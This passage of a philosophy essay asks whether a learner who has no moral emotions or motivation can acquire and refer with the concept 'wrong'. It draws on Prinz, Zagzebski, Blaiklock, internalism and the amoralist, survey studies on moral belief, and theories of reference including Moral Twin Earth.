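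Emotions can matter a great deal to what people find out about morality without being part of the concept of wrong. In *Moral Experience*, Hutton discusses Fred, a convinced utilitarian who has accepted that slavery could be justified in rare circumstances. While watching *Roots*, a television drama about slavery, Fred decides that slavery is obviously wrong and gives up his theory. Hutton argues that Fred's experience consists of emotions such as horror and anguish, and would disappear without them. If he is right, the detached learner cannot discover moral truths in the way that Fred did. But Fred understood the word "wrong" before he watched *Roots*, and his earlier and later views about slavery seem to contain the same concept of wrong.

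Perhaps a species without anger or guilt would never have invented the concept of wrong. That is a claim about how the concept arose, and it is also less like Prinz's thesis than it may sound. Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, separates how people generate a concept from how an individual acquires it. Even if only emotional people could have invented a concept, then, others may still be able to learn it. The detached learner does not have to invent the concept of wrong, because her neighbours already use it.

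### Wrong as what deserves blame

Neo-sentimentalists also connect "wrong" with emotion, but they do not require the person judging to feel anything. They hold that an evaluative concept applies to something if and only if a certain emotion towards it is appropriate. In Blaiklock's examples, a person is pitiful if and only if it is appropriate to pity them, and an action is shameful if and only if it is appropriate to be ashamed of it. For "wrong", the relevant emotions are those involved in blame. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard proposed roughly that an act is wrong if and only if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him.

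Neo-sentimentalism handles a case that is awkward for Prinz. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may feel guilty whenever he dances, and despise other dancers a little, long after he has decided that dancing is not wrong. On Prinz's account, he seems to believe that dancing is wrong, whatever he says, because he has the sentiment. A neo-sentimentalist can accept that he does not believe this. He thinks his guilt is unwarranted, and on the neo-sentimentalist view, to think that is to think that dancing is not wrong.

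On the other hand, young children seem to think that cheating is wrong before they have any thoughts about whether anger is warranted. Neo-sentimentalists must also say what kind of appropriateness they mean. Blaiklock mentions the standard example of a racist joke, which may be inappropriate to laugh at because it is offensive but may still be funny. Similarly, if a tyrant will kill ten hostages unless you become angry with a harmless gardener, you have an excellent reason to be angry with the gardener, but he has done nothing wrong.

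Blaiklock sets such problems aside by considering only cases in which the emotion is appropriate, by which he means correct. Fear of a dog is correct to the extent that the dog is dangerous. We can explain what makes a dog dangerous without mentioning fear, by saying how likely it is to bite. It is harder to explain what makes blame correct without saying that someone did wrong. If the explanation is circular, being told that "wrong" means "deserving blame" will not teach the detached learner what to look for. She would have to learn when blame is deserved from cases, arguments and excuses, as she was already doing with "wrong".

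She may be able to do that. She has noticed that people drop their anger when they learn that an injury was an accident, and she can conclude that anger at Anna would be unwarranted because Anna was saving a life. She can believe this without being angry with anybody, so on this version of neo-sentimentalism she can make a first-person moral judgment. Gibbard's own theory would be harder for her to satisfy. He held that to call a feeling rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. The learner knows that her neighbours accept norms for guilt, but it is less clear what it would mean for her to accept them if she never feels guilt.

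On either version, she might lack a full grasp of guilt. The explanation of "wrong" would then refer to a state she knows only by its causes and effects.

### Concepts that someone must feel to understand

Some philosophers think that this kind of second-hand knowledge is not enough for certain evaluative concepts. *Emotion and Moral Judgment* (Zagzebski 2003) compares "nauseating" with "rude". Whatever makes a person feel sick is nauseating to her, and she cannot be mistaken about it. But a remark can offend her without being rude, or be rude without offending her. Someone who calls a remark rude is therefore saying more about it than that it causes a feeling.

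Zagzebski argues that nobody can fully describe what is offensive about a rude remark without mentioning the offence that people feel at it. If so, "rude" is not an ordinary descriptive word like "square". In her view, to see a remark as rude is to feel offended at it in a distinctive way. She calls "rude" a thick affective concept, and thinks that people can have such a concept only if they have or have had the feeling. Her other examples include "pitiful", "contemptible", "kind", "honest" and "brutal".

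People can still use these words when they feel nothing. Zagzebski describes a process she calls thinning. A woman meets someone in misery, feels pity and says "She is pitiful". Later she says the same about a person she has only read about, without feeling pity, much as a driver who sees the shape of a stop sign in the dark can tell that it is red. Zagzebski thinks the woman can do this because she keeps a faint memory of the feeling. Eventually the woman may say "I ought to help her", which describes the response the situation calls for and contains no thick term.

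Zagzebski treats thin terms such as "wrong", "right" and "ought" differently from "rude". She says that a person can understand thin terms perfectly well without being in an emotional state when using them, and she doubts that people first acquire them through emotion. On her account, the detached learner might have the concept of wrong but lack the concepts of rudeness, pity and brutality. Thick terms would then be harder for the learner than thin ones, although their descriptive content seemed to make them easier.

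But Zagzebski still says that judgments using thin terms make sense only through their connection with more basic judgments that express emotion. In a footnote she considers an amoral person who never learned to see things as pitiful or contemptible. She writes that he might know when to use "wrong", although one may doubt that he really understands it. The detached learner is in much the same position. She can use "wrong" to say which responses a situation calls for, but she has never seen a situation as calling for a response in the way that someone who feels pity does.

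The requirement looks too strong for some of Zagzebski's examples. She counts "lie" as a thick affective concept, but a learner who knows that a lie is a statement meant to deceive can surely recognise lies and understand people who complain about them. "Pitiful" is a better candidate, because it is hard to say what pitiful people have in common apart from our pity. Blaiklock raises a different difficulty, which is that Zagzebski's learners begin by calling things pitiful only when they feel pity, and find out later that pity and pitifulness can each occur without the other. But someone who has no idea that her pity could be misplaced seems only to be voicing it, not judging that a person is pitiful. If so, she needs some idea of the difference from the start, and the feeling alone cannot give her the concept.

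Blaiklock's own position requires less of the learner. He uses the term "emotional experientialism" for the view that emotional experience is essential to understanding evaluative concepts. He rejects its strongest form, which holds that a person who has not had the relevant emotions does not understand such concepts at all. He discusses Peter Goldie's character Irene, an ice scientist who has led such a sheltered life that she has never felt afraid. Irene knows how people fall through ice and that thin ice merits fear. Goldie held that when she is first frightened on the ice, she comes to understand its danger in a new way. Blaiklock thinks Goldie fails to show that she needed to feel fear to gain this new understanding. He allows that Irene already had what he calls a theoretical understanding, which may be enough for applying a concept correctly.

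Blaiklock finds a better argument in an example from Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, who imagine a creature with no emotions. She makes evaluative judgments and understands something by them, but Deonna and Teroni suggest that she misses "the point of our evaluative practices". Blaiklock takes this to mean that she may know that grief is appropriate at a funeral without seeing why. To see why, she would have to know what it is like to value someone and so to be open to being hurt by losing them. He argues that someone who has never grieved could know this by imagining the loss of somebody she loves, but she could not imagine it if she had never felt any emotion.

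It therefore matters what else the detached learner feels. She has no moral feelings, but she may be afraid of dogs, miss a dead brother, or lie awake after a mistake that lost her team a match. If Blaiklock is right, she may be able to use such experiences to work towards an idea of what guilt is like for other people and why a thief might owe it to his victim to feel it. She would have to imagine caring about the victim as she cares about her brother or her team. A learner with no emotions would have nothing to start from. She could still find out that guilt is appropriate after a theft, and perhaps apply "wrong" to the right acts, but she would not understand why anyone should feel bad about them.

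## The view that a moral judgment must be able to move the person who makes it

Suppose the detached learner tells a friend that it would be wrong to take someone else's bicycle, and then takes it without reluctance. The friend would probably conclude that she had not meant what she said. In *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues give the milder example of someone who says that eating meat is wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it. We are likely to doubt that person's sincerity.

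Motivational internalists, who think that moral judgment and motivation necessarily go together, take this doubt as a clue to what moral judgments are. The motivation need not be strong enough to determine what the person does, so a thief who hesitates and then steals is consistent with their view. Kauppinen (2013) explains in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* that internalists think this because making moral judgments would seem pointless if it had no practical effect.

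Internalism also supports one of the main arguments for non-cognitivism. Followers of Hume think a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. So if moral judgments can move people by themselves, they are not ordinary beliefs. Zagzebski rejects the choice between belief and motive. She thinks the most basic moral judgments express emotions, and that this makes them motivating as well as true or false.

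### How close the connection has to be

According to the simplest version of internalism, anyone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it. Depression seems to refute this. A man may be so depressed that he has no inclination to visit his sick mother, although he still thinks he ought to. Zagzebski calls this moral apathy. She thinks non-cognitivists make apathy too hard to explain, while philosophers who treat moral judgments as pure beliefs make it too easy.

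Most internalists therefore add a condition. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith held that someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. For Smith, judging an act right is roughly believing that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. A person who believes this and still has no desire to do it is irrational by her own standard. James Dreier, in "Internalism and Speaker Relativism" (1990), required only that moral judgments motivate people in normal conditions. "Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?", by Strandberg and Björklund, describes a still weaker view called communal internalism, on which a person can make moral judgments without being motivated if she belongs to a society where such judgments generally come with motivation.

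Whether the detached learner can make moral judgments depends on which version of the view is true. On the simplest version, she makes none as long as she remains indifferent. On Smith's, she could judge that theft is wrong and stay indifferent only if she were irrational. If she were rational, the judgment would give her a desire not to steal, and she would no longer be detached. On Dreier's version, the answer depends on whether a person who has never cared about morality counts as normal. Unlike the depressed man, who has lost a motive he once had, she never had one. Communal internalism is compatible with her making moral judgments, because her neighbours supply the motivation, though a whole town of people like her could not make them.

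### Speaking in inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare proposed a test for whether someone who says "I ought to return the bicycle" is making a value judgment. She is making one only if she accepts that agreeing with this statement means also agreeing to the command "Let me return the bicycle". Otherwise she may be reporting that people's accepted standards require her to return it, or that she feels obliged to. The detached learner has no such feeling, so she seems to be left with the report about other people's standards, which is Hare's inverted-commas use of "ought".

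The diagnosis that she is only reporting her neighbours' opinions fits the learner at first. It explains why she applies the word so accurately, since she has studied those opinions, and why she can say "That's wrong" and still take the bicycle. But learning the word this way doesn't show that she still means only what her neighbours say, because everybody learns "wrong" from other people and most go on to form their own opinions.

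### The amoralist

Externalists think that a person can judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink described the amoralist as someone who "recognizes the existence of moral considerations and remains unmoved". Such a person may ask why she should care whether an act is wrong. Brink thought this a real question that deserves an answer, whereas Hare's diagnosis implies that she has not yet judged anything wrong.

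Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gave a fuller example in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999). Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. She urges Patrick to help another such stranger, which he could do with almost no sacrifice. Patrick agrees that he is morally obligated to help, but says that he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret later. Svavarsdóttir thought that he might be lying or confused, or might mean what he says and not care. Internalists want to rule out the last explanation before looking at the evidence, and she argued that they need to justify doing so.

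People like Patrick also seem to use moral words in argument as others do. If he accepts that it is wrong to betray a refugee, he can infer that it is wrong to pay someone else to do it. He can tell Virginia that she is mistaken about another obligation and give a reason that changes her mind. If his word "obligation" referred only to what people say, he and Virginia would be discussing different subjects without noticing.

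This is good evidence that an indifferent person can follow moral reasoning. It is less clear that someone who had never cared could learn to do so. Svavarsdóttir does not say how Patrick was brought up, and the amoralist in another well-known case did once care. Michael Stocker's (1979) politician devoted his youth to relieving suffering around the world. He now wants to help only his family and friends, though he knows he could still help others.

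### Smith's blind speaker

Smith replied to the externalists with the example of a woman blind from birth who uses an instrument that detects how surfaces reflect light. With it, she applies colour words as reliably as sighted people do. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered the word "red", while others would say that mastering it requires being able to have the experience of seeing red. Both sides accept that she is reliable, so her reliability does not settle the matter. Smith argued that an amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" does not show mastery of that word either.

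The analogy is fair as a defence, since it shows only that fluent use is not enough to prove the externalist's case. But using it to conclude that the amoralist has not mastered "wrong" would beg the question. That conclusion assumes that motivation matters to understanding "wrong" in the same way that, on one disputed view, visual experience matters to understanding "red".

The blind woman's case also differs from the amoralist's, because sighted people find out that a tomato is red by having the experience she lacks, whereas people do not usually find out that an act is wrong by noticing that they are disinclined to do it. They consider the injury or the broken promise, and the disinclination follows. Prinz would say that they consult their feelings, but a feeling of horror is not a motive. An amoralist who considers the injury may therefore be telling what is wrong in the ordinary way.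 A learner who only consults her neighbours is much more like the blind woman, with the neighbours as her instrument. How much blind people know about colours is a separate, empirical question.

Smith had a further argument that does not depend on colours. If a friend persuades a good and strong-willed man that he ought to vote for a different party, the man normally becomes inclined to vote for it. Internalists can say that the new judgment produced the new motive. Externalists have to add that good people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thought this made good people sound as if they had a fetish for rightness, when they really care about justice or the welfare of their friends. Externalists can answer that good people can have both concerns, and that wanting to do the right thing is admirable in someone who does not yet know what it is. The argument bears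 only indirectly on the detached learner. If moral judgments by their nature move good people, a judgment that leaves a rational learner indifferent must be a different kind of state.

### "Everyone calls this wrong, but it is not"

We can test Hare's diagnosis by imagining that the learner disagrees with her whole town. The townspeople condemn interfaith marriages, and she says, "Everyone calls this wrong, but it is not." If she meant "what people here call wrong" by "wrong", she would be contradicting herself. But her neighbours would understand her and start to argue. If she means what she says, she is not using the word in the simple inverted-commas sense.

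Defenders of Hare's diagnosis could reply that she is reporting the opinion her neighbours would hold if they knew more or thought more consistently. This covers many of the grounds she might have. She may be predicting, for example, that they would drop the condemnation once they saw that it conflicts with their other beliefs about marriage.

To rule this out, she would have to say that the marriages would be permissible even if her neighbours still condemned them after learning all the facts and removing every inconsistency from their views. She could argue that the couple want to marry and nobody loses by it. She would then be treating these facts as reasons, not only as influences on other people. An externalist can compare her to a chess teacher who sees that a move is a blunder without caring who wins. Internalists can object that the rules of chess define winning, whereas the learner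 must choose between the couple's wishes and, say, loyalty to the town's ancestors, and it is unclear how she could choose if neither matters to her. The objection is serious, but ordinary people also defend such choices with arguments, and she can follow those. We should not ask more of her than of them, and on Jackson's moral functionalism nobody could be right to reject what everyone would believe after the fullest reflection.

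Disagreeing with everyone would not satisfy the philosophers who think the blind woman has not mastered "red". In a room with a hidden red lamp, she could consult her instrument and truthfully say, "Everyone calls this wall red, but it is white." Her disagreement shows that she is talking about the wall, not about other people's opinions of it, just as the learner's disagreement shows that she is talking about the marriages. But neither disagreement shows that the speaker has the same concept as everyone else.

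Dreier imagined a speaker of this kind, a politician who rejects his friends' individualism and says that what is really good is to spend one's life helping other people (quoted in Shields 2016, *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*). Yet the politician has no urge to help the less fortunate himself, and he promotes self-reliance at every opportunity. He cannot be echoing his friends, since he contradicts them. Dreier concluded that he is using "good" either insincerely or incorrectly. The example is somewhat loaded, because the politician works against what he calls good, so we have reason to suspect that he really values the opposite, whereas the learner is only indifferent.

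### What people say about an unmoved speaker

Both sides appeal to what competent speakers would say about such cases, but philosophers are divided. In one survey of 102 metaethicists, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 accepted or leaned towards externalism. Several researchers have therefore asked non-philosophers.

Shaun Nichols (2002) told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says he knows hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, 85 per cent said yes, which Nichols took as evidence against Smith's internalism. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) asked 93 people online the same question, word for word, and only 48 per cent said yes. They also pointed out that the story does not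 say that John is rational, or that he has no motivation at all to hold back.

The researchers wrote a new story in which a woman chooses between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it is the sort of thing she classifies as "morally wrong", but she doesn't have the slightest impulse to take it. The researchers varied the explanation for this lack of impulse. In one version, her preference for the other phone overcame her moral motivation after a struggle. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question.

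| The woman in the story | Said she understands that it is wrong | Said she believes that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has moral motivation, but a stronger desire wins | 85% | 80% |
| Is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| Lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| Is unmoved for no stated reason | 55% | 36% |
| Calls acts wrong only because others do, and is unmoved | 51% | 45% |

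Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume moral judgments will motivate, except when they can see what has blocked the motivation. This would fit a version of internalism with an added condition, like Smith's or Dreier's. The evidence is only suggestive, because some of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

The woman in the last row closely resembles the detached learner at the start. She classifies murder and theft as wrong only because she thinks most people do, yet 45 per cent of participants said she believed it was wrong not to take the left phone, almost the same proportion as for the woman without empathy. People may therefore say "she believes it is wrong" of someone who is only repeating what others think. When the researchers asked whether she "herself thinks" it wrong, the figure fell to 20 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the woman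 without empathy. The researchers conclude that most people probably have an internalist understanding of moral belief. But participants split almost evenly over whether the woman without empathy, who has no moral motivation, "herself thinks" it wrong, and that question is the closest to a first-person moral judgment.

An earlier survey gave externalists more support. Strandberg and Björklund told 176 people, nearly all of them students, about a woman who watches a television programme about a famine but has no motivation to give money. They asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give some. Seventy-six per cent said yes, and 79 per cent did when the story added that she was mentally healthy. In a follow-up study, 81 per cent thought that everyone in a society could think some acts were morally required even if none of them was ever motivated to do any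 of those acts, which counts against communal internalism. Björnsson and colleagues object that some people may have taken "could" to mean "for all we know".

Only 42 per cent said yes when the woman was a psychopath who could not empathise with others. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that participants thought such a person could not make moral judgments at all. If so, the detached learner's lack of feeling would count against her more than her lack of motivation. (Research on real people with psychopathy is a better guide to what they can judge.)

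### Understanding, believing and thinking "on some level"

One suggestion is that people were readier to say that the woman understood than that she believed because "understands" drew attention to her knowledge of what others think. Shields tested this with acts on which there is no consensus. In one story, Jane is about to have an abortion because she does not want to be a parent. She and her friend Sandy agree that people are divided over whether this is immoral. Sandy argues that it is, and Jane says that she agrees but does not care. Saying that Jane "understands" that it is wrong implies that it is wrong, so Shields kept only the answers of those who thought the act wrong themselves, which left 77 of 400 participants across this story and one about marijuana. They still tended to say that the unmoved character understood that the act was wrong but did not believe it. Knowledge of a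 consensus can hardly explain this in Jane's case, because she knew that there was none.

In another experiment, with 139 people, Shields described characters who did something wrong, such as buying $150 headphones that had rung up at $15 by mistake. He told some participants that the character believed the act was wrong and others that she understood it was. Those who read "believes" were somewhat more inclined to say that she felt guilty. People may expect moral feeling to accompany belief more than understanding, but the effect was small, and they could expect the feeling without thinking that belief requires it.

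*In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, by Buckwalter and Turri, offers a broader explanation based on a distinction between thin and thick belief. Thin belief is only taking something to be true, while thick belief also involves some emotion or commitment, such as liking that it is true or acting on it. (These labels are unrelated to thin and thick terms.) The authors told participants about Michael, a conscientious worker in a sandwich shop who becomes resentful, loses all motivation to be honest and lies about his overtime. Only 17 per cent said that he believes he ought to tell the truth, but 76 per cent said that he thinks so "at least on some level". The same change of wording raised the share who attributed the belief from 46 to 69 per cent for a politician who had lost interest in the poor, and from 65 to 87 per cent for a copy editor who no longer bothered to correct comma splices, so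 the pattern is not limited to morality.

Buckwalter and Turri conclude that internalists are right about thick belief, externalists are right about thin belief, and their dispute is merely verbal. Although "on some level" is a broad phrase, only 6 per cent of people applied it to a politician who had never supported any help for the poor.

That comparison also limits what we can conclude from the experiments about the detached learner. The resentful worker, the jaded politician and the copy editor had all cared once, and each remembered the reasons for acting differently, so participants may have credited them with a belief left over from that time. Participants gave almost no credit to the politician who had never cared, but he had also never called anything wrong. None of the stories is about someone who has never cared but uses the word "wrong" fluently.

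### What a survey can show about a concept

Externalists would have had to explain why they disagreed with most people if nearly everyone had found Patrick unintelligible, and so would internalists if nearly everyone had accepted him. The actual answers are mixed, and depend so heavily on the wording that neither side can claim ordinary usage plainly supports it. People might also use the word "believes" for somewhat different states. Or they might be answering a question about what is likely rather than what is possible, since someone who calls an act wrong and feels no reluctance at all is usually insincere.

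Some philosophers think the surveys address the wrong question. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Motivational Internalism*, Prinz wants to treat internalism as a psychological claim rather than a conceptual one, and to support it with evidence about how moral judgment works. Björnsson and colleagues similarly allow that, even if people would call an indifferent person's opinion a moral belief, it might differ so much from ordinary moral judgments that a good psychological theory would classify it separately.

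The surveys also concern the concept of belief, not the concept of wrong that the learner is trying to acquire. A participant who denies that the woman with the phone "believes" it is wrong is applying the concept of belief, perhaps correctly. But the woman could still have the concept of wrong and use it to wonder, to infer and to understand Virginia's argument, even if none of her thoughts counted as believing that an act was wrong.

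## Whether the learned word refers to the same thing

Suppose the detached learner grows up in a town that keeps slaves. Her neighbours call theft and perjury wrong, but not slavery. A visitor tells her that slavery is wrong, and she replies that it is not. If her word "wrong" refers to the same thing as the visitor's, she is badly mistaken. If it refers to whatever her town condemns, her reply is true, and she and the visitor are talking about different things.

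A word's reference is what it stands for. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference although they express different concepts, so the learner's word could refer to the same thing as the visitor's even if she lacks his concept. Whether it does depends on what connects a word to its reference, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Descriptions and commonplaces

On one account, a word refers to whatever fits a description that speakers associate with it. *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics* (Yetter-Chappell and Chappell, 2012) gives the example that "water" refers to whatever is the clear, odourless liquid around here. H₂O fits that description, so someone who knew all the microphysical facts could work out that water is H₂O.

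Moral functionalism treats "wrong" similarly, with a network of commonplaces as the description. The learner can know these commonplaces as truths about other people, so on this account her word refers to whatever her neighbours' word refers to. It might fail to do so only if she had to feel guilt to understand the commonplaces that mention it.

Whether her word "wrong" also refers to what the visitor's does depends on how far their two communities' moral assumptions agree. If the town assumes that people can be owned and the visitor assumes that they cannot, a single property is unlikely to fit both sets of assumptions. Jackson would look instead at what each community would accept after the fullest reflection, but that helps only if they would end up agreeing.

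### Causes

In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd compared moral words with names of natural kinds, such as "water". People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry, and dealing with it gradually corrected their beliefs about it. Boyd held that a moral word likewise refers to the property that causally regulates its use, which is roughly the property that tends to make what people say with the word more accurate over time.

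This account also favours the learner. She learns "wrong" from her neighbours, so whatever regulates their use of the word regulates hers too. One could object that she is responding only to what they say, not to the wrongness of any act. But somebody who knows about earthquakes only from the radio still uses the word "earthquake" to refer to earthquakes, not broadcasts. The objection is stronger if the learner would go on repeating what her neighbours say after finding out that they had made it up.

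Ruth Millikan has a different causal account, on which a word's meaning depends on what has kept people using it. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, explains it with Millikan's example of beavers, which splash their tails to signal danger. Beavers are nervous, so most splashes are false alarms. The splash still means danger, because taking cover helps the other beavers only when there is danger.

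Dowell draws from this a modest view of what it takes to be competent with a word. A blind child may know water only by its taste and feel, and may have met it only in bathtubs and cups. She would go wrong in a place where some other liquid felt the same. But where she lives, her method works often enough for her to ask for water and to learn about it from other people, and that is all the competence she needs. By this standard the learner is competent with "wrong" if watching and listening to her neighbours works often enough. Moral feeling would be one method among several. (Millikan does not treat moral words this way herself. Dowell is describing an option for philosophers who think that moral words work like ordinary descriptive ones.)

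The beaver example also shows that a signal can keep its meaning even if most uses of it are mistaken. The town could therefore misjudge many acts and still refer to wrongness, provided that its correct verdicts explain why people keep using the word. They may explain it, since a town is easier to live in when its members condemn theft and perjury. But the word may survive mainly because the owners use it to keep their slaves obedient. In that case the town's word, and therefore the learner's, might refer to whatever threatens the owners.

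### Deciding and blaming

Hare thought that two groups mean the same thing by "good" if both use it to commend, even when they apply it to different kinds of people. In *The Language of Morals* he imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals, a story that Plunkett and Sundell retell in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) while disowning its stereotype of native peoples. The missionary and the islanders both use "good" as their general word of praise, but he applies it to people who are meek and gentle, and they apply it to people who are bold and collect many scalps. His choices surprise the islanders, but they understand that he is praising someone. Hare thought that he and the islanders plainly disagree about who is good. If the meaning of "good" depended on which people speakers apply it to, they would only be talking about different things.

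Other philosophers have used a word's role to explain its reference. According to Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets* (this is Robert Williams, not Bernard), Ralph Wedgwood suggested in 2001 that what matters is how the concept of wrong guides decisions. A person who judges an act wrong goes on to judge that, all things considered, it would be better not to do it. Williams works with blame instead. On his working assumption, a concept has the role of wrongness if two things are true of the person who has it:

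- Judging that someone's act falls under the concept makes her blame that person, unless she thinks there was an excuse.
- Judging that the act does not fall under it stops her from blaming that person.

His thesis is that any concept with this role refers to wrongness, however mistaken the thinker may be about which acts are wrong.

The learner's concept does not have this role, because she never blames anyone. Her word might still refer to wrongness, since the thesis gives only a sufficient condition for doing so, and Williams allows that several different roles might each be sufficient. She could perhaps satisfy Wedgwood's condition without any moral feeling if she began to consider what is wrong when deciding what it would be best to do. At first she uses the word only for prediction, so on an account of this kind, nothing connects it to wrongness until she begins to use it in making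 decisions.

### Relying on other speakers

Hilary Putnam admitted in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he was relying on people who could tell them apart. Tyler Burge (1979) imagined a man who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this. Burge thought that the man had held a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a true belief about some other ailment that he called "arthritis".

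Schroeter (2008), in *Why be an anti-individualist?*, argues that this way of thinking about concepts is part of being a responsible thinker. Reasonable people are committed to improving their ideas when they learn something surprising about the world, so they already treat their concepts as depending on facts they may not know.

If Putnam and Burge are right, the learner's word "wrong" refers to whatever her neighbours' word refers to, as long as she intends to use it as they do and accepts correction. She can rely on her neighbours for the word's reference without accepting all their verdicts, even though right and wrong, unlike trees, have no agreed experts. A patient can accept his doctor's explanation of what arthritis is and still doubt, perhaps rightly, that he has it in his knee. Similarly, the learner can use "wrong" to refer to whatever her neighbours use it to refer to and still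 wonder whether they have misjudged slavery.

The learner must intend to use "wrong" as other speakers do. If she has decided to use it simply as a label for what people around her condemn, she has settled its reference herself rather than relying on them for it.

### Moral Twin Earth

Descriptions, causal connections and reliance on other speakers could each let the learner refer to the same thing as her neighbours without sharing their feelings. None of them guarantees that her neighbours refer to the same thing as the visitor. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this into a general problem for moral realists in a series of papers beginning in 1991.

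They adapted Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Travellers from Earth suppose at first that the local word "water" means what theirs does, but change their minds when they find out about XYZ. A local who says "Water is not H₂O" is not contradicting us.

On Moral Twin Earth, people use words such as "good" and "wrong" to evaluate acts and persons, much as we do, but a different natural property regulates their use of these words. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell suppose, for example, that our praise responds to whether acts maximise happiness, while praise on Moral Twin Earth responds to whether they conform to Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on a principle that one could not will everyone to follow. Williams tells a similar story about two societies,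 Utilitas and Kantopia. A Kantopian thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many, and a citizen of Utilitas thinks it is not wrong.

If the causal account is correct, both speak the truth about different properties, just as we and the Twin Earthlings do about different liquids. But it seems to Horgan and Timmons, and to many other philosophers, that these people disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words do not get their reference the way "water" does. They also thought that one could construct a similar planet for any naturalist theory of moral reference, meaning one on which moral words refer to natural properties. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, counts moral functionalism among the views at risk. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers regard the objection as fatal to any version of naturalist realism it applies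 to.

The slave town is a more realistic version of Moral Twin Earth. If the townspeople's word "wrong" refers to something different from the visitor's, then "Slavery is not wrong" may be true when they say it. The learner's word would refer to the same thing as theirs, and not to what the visitor means in calling slavery wrong.

Naturalists might reply that reference depends on how people would use a word if they reasoned better. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell argue that this leads to a dilemma. If reasoning better only means being better informed and more consistent, people with different starting points could settle on different coherent moral views. If it also requires correct moral insight, they would agree, but the naturalist still has to explain what makes one of those views correct, since the natural facts seem to favour none of them.

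Moral-Mary is an imaginary character who knows every natural fact but has no moral concepts until somebody gives them to her. Even then, if she is perfectly logical but has no special moral insight, she cannot decide between consequentialism, on which only the results of acts matter, and its rivals. She knows far more than the detached learner ever could. If Yetter-Chappell and Chappell are right, data and consistency alone will not lead the learner, or a person with moral feelings, to the moral truth.

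*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* contends that causal theories also have trouble determining whether two normative thoughts of the same person have the same content. Suppose the learner leaves the slave town, lives among abolitionists for twenty years, and says, "I used to think slavery was permissible, but I was mistaken." If a different property now regulates her use of "wrong", she may not be contradicting her younger self.

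### Disagreement without a shared reference

Plunkett and Sundell reject the step from disagreement to shared meaning, both in Hare's argument and in Horgan and Timmons's. They think that people often disagree about how to use a word while each uses it in their own way, and they call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. For instance, two councillors who know all the facts about a caravan may argue about whether it is a "home". Each may mean something slightly different by the word, but they really disagree about how the council should use it, especially if only homes get a rubbish collection. People can have such a dispute without realising it. The missionary and the islanders might therefore mean different things by "good" and still disagree.

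This reply works better for ordinary speakers than for the learner. The slave owner and the visitor each want people to condemn some acts and not others, so they have something to negotiate about even if their words refer to different things. The learner has no preference about what people condemn and, at first, no view about how they ought to use the word. If her word and the visitor's refer to different things, she and the visitor may have no disagreement left.

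Dowell grants that we seem to disagree with the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth, but denies that this is evidence about what moral words mean. Putnam's travellers are using a word they know how to use when they refuse to call XYZ "water". But to judge that we disagree with people on Moral Twin Earth, we have to compare our word with one from an imaginary language we do not speak, and knowing how to use a word does not require skill at such comparisons. A person can talk well about elms without being able to tell which words in other possible languages would mean "elm". Children learn moral words early, and the average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many from a single encounter, so it would be surprising if learning "wrong" also gave them a linguist's skill at translating an unknown language.

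Dowell's argument is persuasive about distant planets, but it does less to solve the problem of mistaken communities. Defenders and opponents of slavery argued in the same language and answered each other's reasons, and Dowell accepts such ordinary uses of words as evidence about their meaning. But people who share a language also share much of a word's history, which makes it easier for a causal theory to explain why they refer to the same thing.

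Laura and François Schroeter give shared history a larger role. In their view, people share a meaning if they take part in a connected practice of using a word and treat one another as talking about the same thing, even if they disagree about how to recognise it. The word then refers to whatever makes best sense of the practice as a whole. The slave owner, the visitor and the learner can all belong to one practice, despite the learner's indifference. But the learner is excluded if she only studies the conversation and never takes her neighbours to be talking about a subject on which she too might be right or wrong. Moral Twin Earth is a harder case for this view, because its inhabitants share no history with us before we meet them.

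### Properties that attract reference

Williams tries to explain why even people with no common history would refer to the same thing. He draws on an idea associated with David Lewis, that some properties are easier to refer to than others, so a word can refer to one of them even if it fits only roughly.

Williams's own version begins with a question about how to interpret a person. Suppose she has seen 500 green emeralds and expects the next one to be green too. We could take her to believe that all emeralds are green, or that all emeralds are grue, where something is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and first observed later. Until that date, both interpretations fit everything she has seen. Williams prefers the first because it makes her more responsive to reasons. Her observations give her reason to believe that emeralds are green, but not that they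 are grue.

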